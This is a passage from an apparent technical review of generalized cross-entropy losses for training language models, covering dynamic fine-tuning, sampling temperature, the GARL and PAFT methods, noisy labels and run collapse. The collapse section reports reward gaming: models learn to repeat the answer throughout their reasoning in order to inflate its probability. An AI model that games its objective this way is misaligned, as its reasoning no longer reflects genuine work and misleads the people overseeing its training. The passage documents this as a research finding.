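Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, arrived at q = 1 from reinforcement learning, where a model writes its own answers and training reinforces those that earn a reward. They show that the log-loss gradient has the form of a reinforcement-learning gradient in which the reward for matching the example's token is 1/p, which is larger when the model was less likely to write that token. To cancel the 1/p, they multiply each token's log loss by that token's p, a method they call dynamic fine-tuning.

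The program has to treat the multiplier as a constant when it computes gradients. The gradient is then p times the log-loss gradient, which is the gradient of GCE at q = 1. Wu and colleagues also write their loss as −p log p. If someone implements that expression and lets the gradient flow through both factors, the result is Blurry Loss with γ = 1, which trains the model to lower the probability of every token with p below 0.37. In PyTorch, `p.detach()` prevents this, as does using 1 − p as the loss.

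Li and colleagues largely copied the maths set-up of Wu and colleagues, so it is no surprise that their results agree. Trained on 100,000 worked solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 37.2% with dynamic fine-tuning and 23.6% with log loss. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had asked online, log loss raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while dynamic fine-tuning lowered it to 30.1%. Wu and colleagues conclude that their method reinforces a model's existing predictions and that log loss is better for teaching new facts.

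### How much of the maths gain is sharper sampling?

The large gains in maths may have another cause, which neither paper tests. With a flexible model, GCE raises the frequencies in the training data to the power 1/(1 − q) and rescales them. Sampling from a trained model at temperature T does the same with the power 1/T. In the ideal case, training at q = 0.7 is therefore equivalent to training with log loss and then sampling at a temperature of 0.3. At q = 1 the equivalent temperature is 0, where the model always writes its most probable token.

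Both groups tested maths by sampling at a temperature of 1.0. At that temperature, a model trained with log loss regularly draws improbable tokens, one of which can ruin a long solution, while a model trained at q = 1 rarely draws them. Li and colleagues tested medicine and the puzzles at a temperature of 0, which removes this difference, and q = 1 had no advantage on those tasks. Part of the contrast between maths and medicine could therefore come from the temperature rather than the models' knowledge.

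Two experiments fit this explanation. Wu and colleagues sampled four solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, kept about 140,000 correct ones and trained the same model on them. These solutions had correct final answers and were in the model's own style, so they contained little that a robust loss would need to down-weight. Dynamic fine-tuning still reached 35.4%, compared with 24.0% for log loss on correct solutions sampled in the same way. Li and colleagues found that training only on the 10% of tokens with the highest starting p gave the best maths results for every loss they tried. A model can learn little new mathematics from tokens it already predicts almost perfectly, but training on them can make it apply what it has already learned more consistently.

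The explanation cannot account for everything, because log loss lowered AIME scores relative to a base model sampled at the same temperature. A direct test would sample each model at its own best temperature. If a high q produces a large gain, this test is worth running first, because lowering the temperature requires no training.

### Scoring the final answer instead of the text

For many problems, only the final answer matters. Lin and Ie apply the GCE formula to P, the chance that the model reaches the correct final answer by any line of reasoning:

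L_q = (1 − P^q)/q

(Their own symbol q is 1 minus the q used here. All values below are converted.)

At q = 1 the loss is 1 − P, where P is the probability that the model answers correctly. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and any other answer gets 0, P is also the expected reward, so minimising the loss maximises expected reward, as in reinforcement learning. As q approaches 0, the loss approaches −log P, and minimising it is maximum likelihood, as in supervised training. Values of q between 0 and 1 interpolate between the two.

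Applying q to tokens and applying it to final answers can have very different effects. Suppose a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts. A training text contains a correct solution of 100 tokens in an unfamiliar style, with p = 0.95 on 90 tokens and p = 0.05 on the other 10. The table shows how much of the log-loss gradient remains at q = 0.7, depending on which probability goes into the formula:

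| Probability used | Value | Gradient kept |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar token | 0.95 | 96% |
| An unfamiliar token | 0.05 | 12% |
| The whole text | 10⁻¹⁵ | almost none |
| The correct final answer, by any reasoning | 0.4 | 53% |

The probability of the whole text is the product of its token probabilities, so it is tiny for any long text, good or bad. When Wu and colleagues used it as the weight, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.8%, no better than before training. With a separate weight for each token, it scored 31.6%. The probability of a correct final answer does not have this problem, because it is summed over all the texts that reach that answer and does not depend on one particular wording.

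The two uses also treat mistakes differently. Suppose a text contains the line "7 × 8 = 54, and 54 + 6 = 60". The model gives the wrong "54" a p of 0.01, but after that number, it gives "60" a p of 0.95. With q = 0.7 applied per token, "54" keeps 4% of its gradient and "60" keeps 96%. This is reasonable because 54 + 6 is 60, and the model can still learn from the correct parts of a flawed solution. If q applies to the final answer instead, and the model reaches 60 in 0.1% of its attempts, the whole example keeps 0.8% of its gradient.

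### Why high q starts slowly when correct answers are rare

Relative to reward maximisation, GCE multiplies each example's gradient by P^(q−1). This factor is 1 at q = 1 and grows as q falls, most of all for problems the model almost never solves. If P is one in a billion, the factor is 5.6 million at q = 0.25 and a billion for log loss. When Lin and Ie gave Qwen 3 0.6B questions without any instructions, they estimated that P was at most 10⁻⁸ for every question in the first batch.

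To see what this means for training time, let the parameters move steadily against the gradient of one example. The rate at which P grows is then

dP/dt = P^(1+q) × s²

where s is the length of the gradient of log P. If s stays constant at 1, the time to get from a small starting value P₀ to a target δ is

(P₀^(−q) − δ^(−q))/q

For P₀ = 10⁻⁹ and a target of 0.5, this gives:

| q | Time |
|---|---|
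| q → 0 (log loss) | 20 |
| 0.15 | 142 |
| 0.25 | 707 |
| 0.5 | 63,000 |
| 1 (reward maximisation) | 1,000,000,000 |

Lin and Ie prove that these times are lower limits, up to a constant, for any model in which s is bounded. Training on many examples at once, or in separate steps, still takes at least as long as the limit for the easiest example. The limits don't predict the number of training steps, because Lin and Ie train with AdamW, which enlarges gradients that are small on every example. But AdamW doesn't change the relative weights of the examples, which still depend on q.

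The same factor speeds up the fitting of wrong answers. In a simple model with two answers and a noise rate η, a wrong answer that starts at a small probability r takes about r^(−q)/(qη) time to gain a substantial share of the probability. Under log loss it takes only log(1/r)/η, and at q = 1 the wrong answer never gains a substantial share.

Lin and Ie use this trade-off to explain the usual way of training reasoning models. Developers first fine-tune on worked solutions with log loss, which gets the model started, then switch to reinforcement learning, which resists errors. In GCE's terms, this switch raises q from 0 to 1 in one step. Li, Xia and colleagues gradually raise q while training image classifiers for the same reason. Lin and Ie suggest raising q gradually for reasoning models too, but leave this for future work.

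### Estimating the chance of a correct answer

Nobody can compute P exactly, because it is a sum over every possible line of reasoning. Lin and Ie estimate it by sampling M lines of reasoning from the model, usually 32. They append the correct answer to each one and record w, the probability the model assigns to that answer given that reasoning. The average of the w values estimates P.

They then use one of two methods. Gradient-amplified RL (GARL) estimates the reward-maximising gradient from all the samples and multiplies it by P^(q−1). Posterior-attenuated fine-tuning (PAFT) resamples lines of reasoning in proportion to w, trains on them with log loss, and multiplies the gradient by P^q.

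Suppose four sampled lines of reasoning have w values of 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0, so the estimate of P is 0.25. At q = 0.25, GARL multiplies the reward gradient by 2.8. PAFT resamples from the four, picking the first 80% of the time and the second 20%, then multiplies the log-loss gradient by 0.71. The two methods give the same gradient on average, but GARL's estimate varies less because it doesn't resample.

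Both estimators are biased at any q below 1. The same samples are used to estimate the gradient and the P that rescales it, so errors in the two do not average out. The bias is roughly proportional to (1 − q)P^(q−1)/M, so it shrinks with more samples M and grows as P falls. Log loss (q = 0) therefore has the fastest start but the least reliable gradient, which is one reason to expect a q between 0 and 1 to do best.

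*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects the same two ends in another way. It starts from the series

−log P = (1 − P) + (1 − P)²/2 + (1 − P)³/3 + …

Keeping only the first term gives reward maximisation, and (1 − P)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail. The method keeps more terms when more computing power is available for sampling. With T terms, the gradient is at most T times the gradient for reward maximisation, whereas GCE's factor has no upper limit as P falls. Lin and Ie point out that this method also learns nothing from a question when every sampled answer is wrong. GARL still has a gradient in that case, because w is never exactly zero in a real model.

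### Starting without instructions

Lin and Ie tested GARL on questions about financial reports (FinQA) and on two sets of questions that require combining several facts (HotPotQA and MuSiQue). The models received the bare questions, with no task description and no explanation of the answer format. For comparison, they ran GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that reinforces sampled answers scoring above the average of their group. These are single-attempt accuracies on FinQA:

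| Training | Qwen 3 0.6B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GARL, q = 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GARL, q = 0.75 | 0% | not run | 0% |
| GARL, q = 0.5 | 0% | not run | 43.7% |
| GARL, q = 0.25 | 30.5% | 0% | 45.2% |
| GARL, q = 0.15 | not run | 45.0% | not run |
| GARL, log loss | 21.9% | 38.4% | 33.8% |
| GRPO with instructions | 30.1% | 46.9% | 19.5% |

In the last row, GRPO had written instructions and a more lenient reward that depended only on the final answer. GARL had neither, but it came close to that GRPO result on the two Qwen models and far exceeded it on Gemma.

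Each model had a sharp threshold for q above which training stalled from the start, and accuracy was usually best just below it. The larger Qwen model needed a lower q than the smaller one, so larger models do not always need a higher q. However, the larger model's runs used half as many samples per question and twice the learning rate, which may have affected the threshold. Gemma needed q = 0.25 or less on MuSiQue, though q = 0.5 was low enough on the other two datasets.

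When given instructions, Qwen 3 0.6B already got about 10% of its FinQA attempts right before training, and q then mattered much less. After training with q = 0.25, 0.75 or 1, the accuracy of a majority vote over 16 answers was between 37.6% and 38.7%.

### Wrong answers in the training set

To test noisy supervision, Lin and Ie replaced 20% of the FinQA training answers with answers taken from other questions. They again trained Qwen 3 0.6B without instructions:

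| Measure | Log loss, clean | Log loss, noisy | q = 0.25, clean | q = 0.25, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 21.9% | 15.6% | 30.5% | 29.6% |
| Majority vote of 16 | 33.5% | 27.3% | 38.6% | 38.1% |

The wrong answers lowered both measures by more than 6 points with log loss, but by less than 1 point with q = 0.25. A q this low can protect well because a model is very unlikely to reach a random wrong answer by reasoning. At q = 0.25, an answer with P = 0.0001 keeps 10% of its log-loss gradient, while one with P = 0.5 keeps 84%.

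The results with noisy labels come from single runs, and they exclude higher values of q because models trained with those values never began to learn. Random answers are also the easiest kind of label error to resist. GCE would help less if the answer key repeated a common mistake, such as forgetting to convert a fraction to a percentage.

### Runs that collapse

A training run can collapse even after learning well. When Gemma trained on MuSiQue at q = 0.25, its majority-vote accuracy on validation questions reached 58.1% at step 250 but fell to 0.3% by step 300. The gradients had grown more than a hundredfold, and 90% of the reasoning traces reached the length limit. Restarting from step 250 with the examples in a different order avoided the collapse in all three attempts, so the collapse was partly due to chance.

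With instructions, GARL on Qwen 3 0.6B also collapsed on HotPotQA and MuSiQue whenever it had learned anything. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth prevented the collapse for two epochs, but in longer HotPotQA runs accuracy still fell from about 57% to between 2% and 13% near the end of the fourth epoch.

PAFT declined more gradually. The cause affects any method that rewards reasoning for making the answer probable, because the easiest way to do that is to state the answer beforehand. On HotPotQA, the model's reasoning mentioned the correct answer about 4 times on average at first and 50 times by the end, when 84% of its sentences repeated earlier ones. Giving no weight to reasoning that hit the length limit stopped the late decline but did not raise the best accuracy.

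Recording the gradient norm and answer length at each step makes these failures easy to notice. Lin and Ie checked validation accuracy every 50 steps and kept the best model, so the collapses do not affect the accuracies in their tables.
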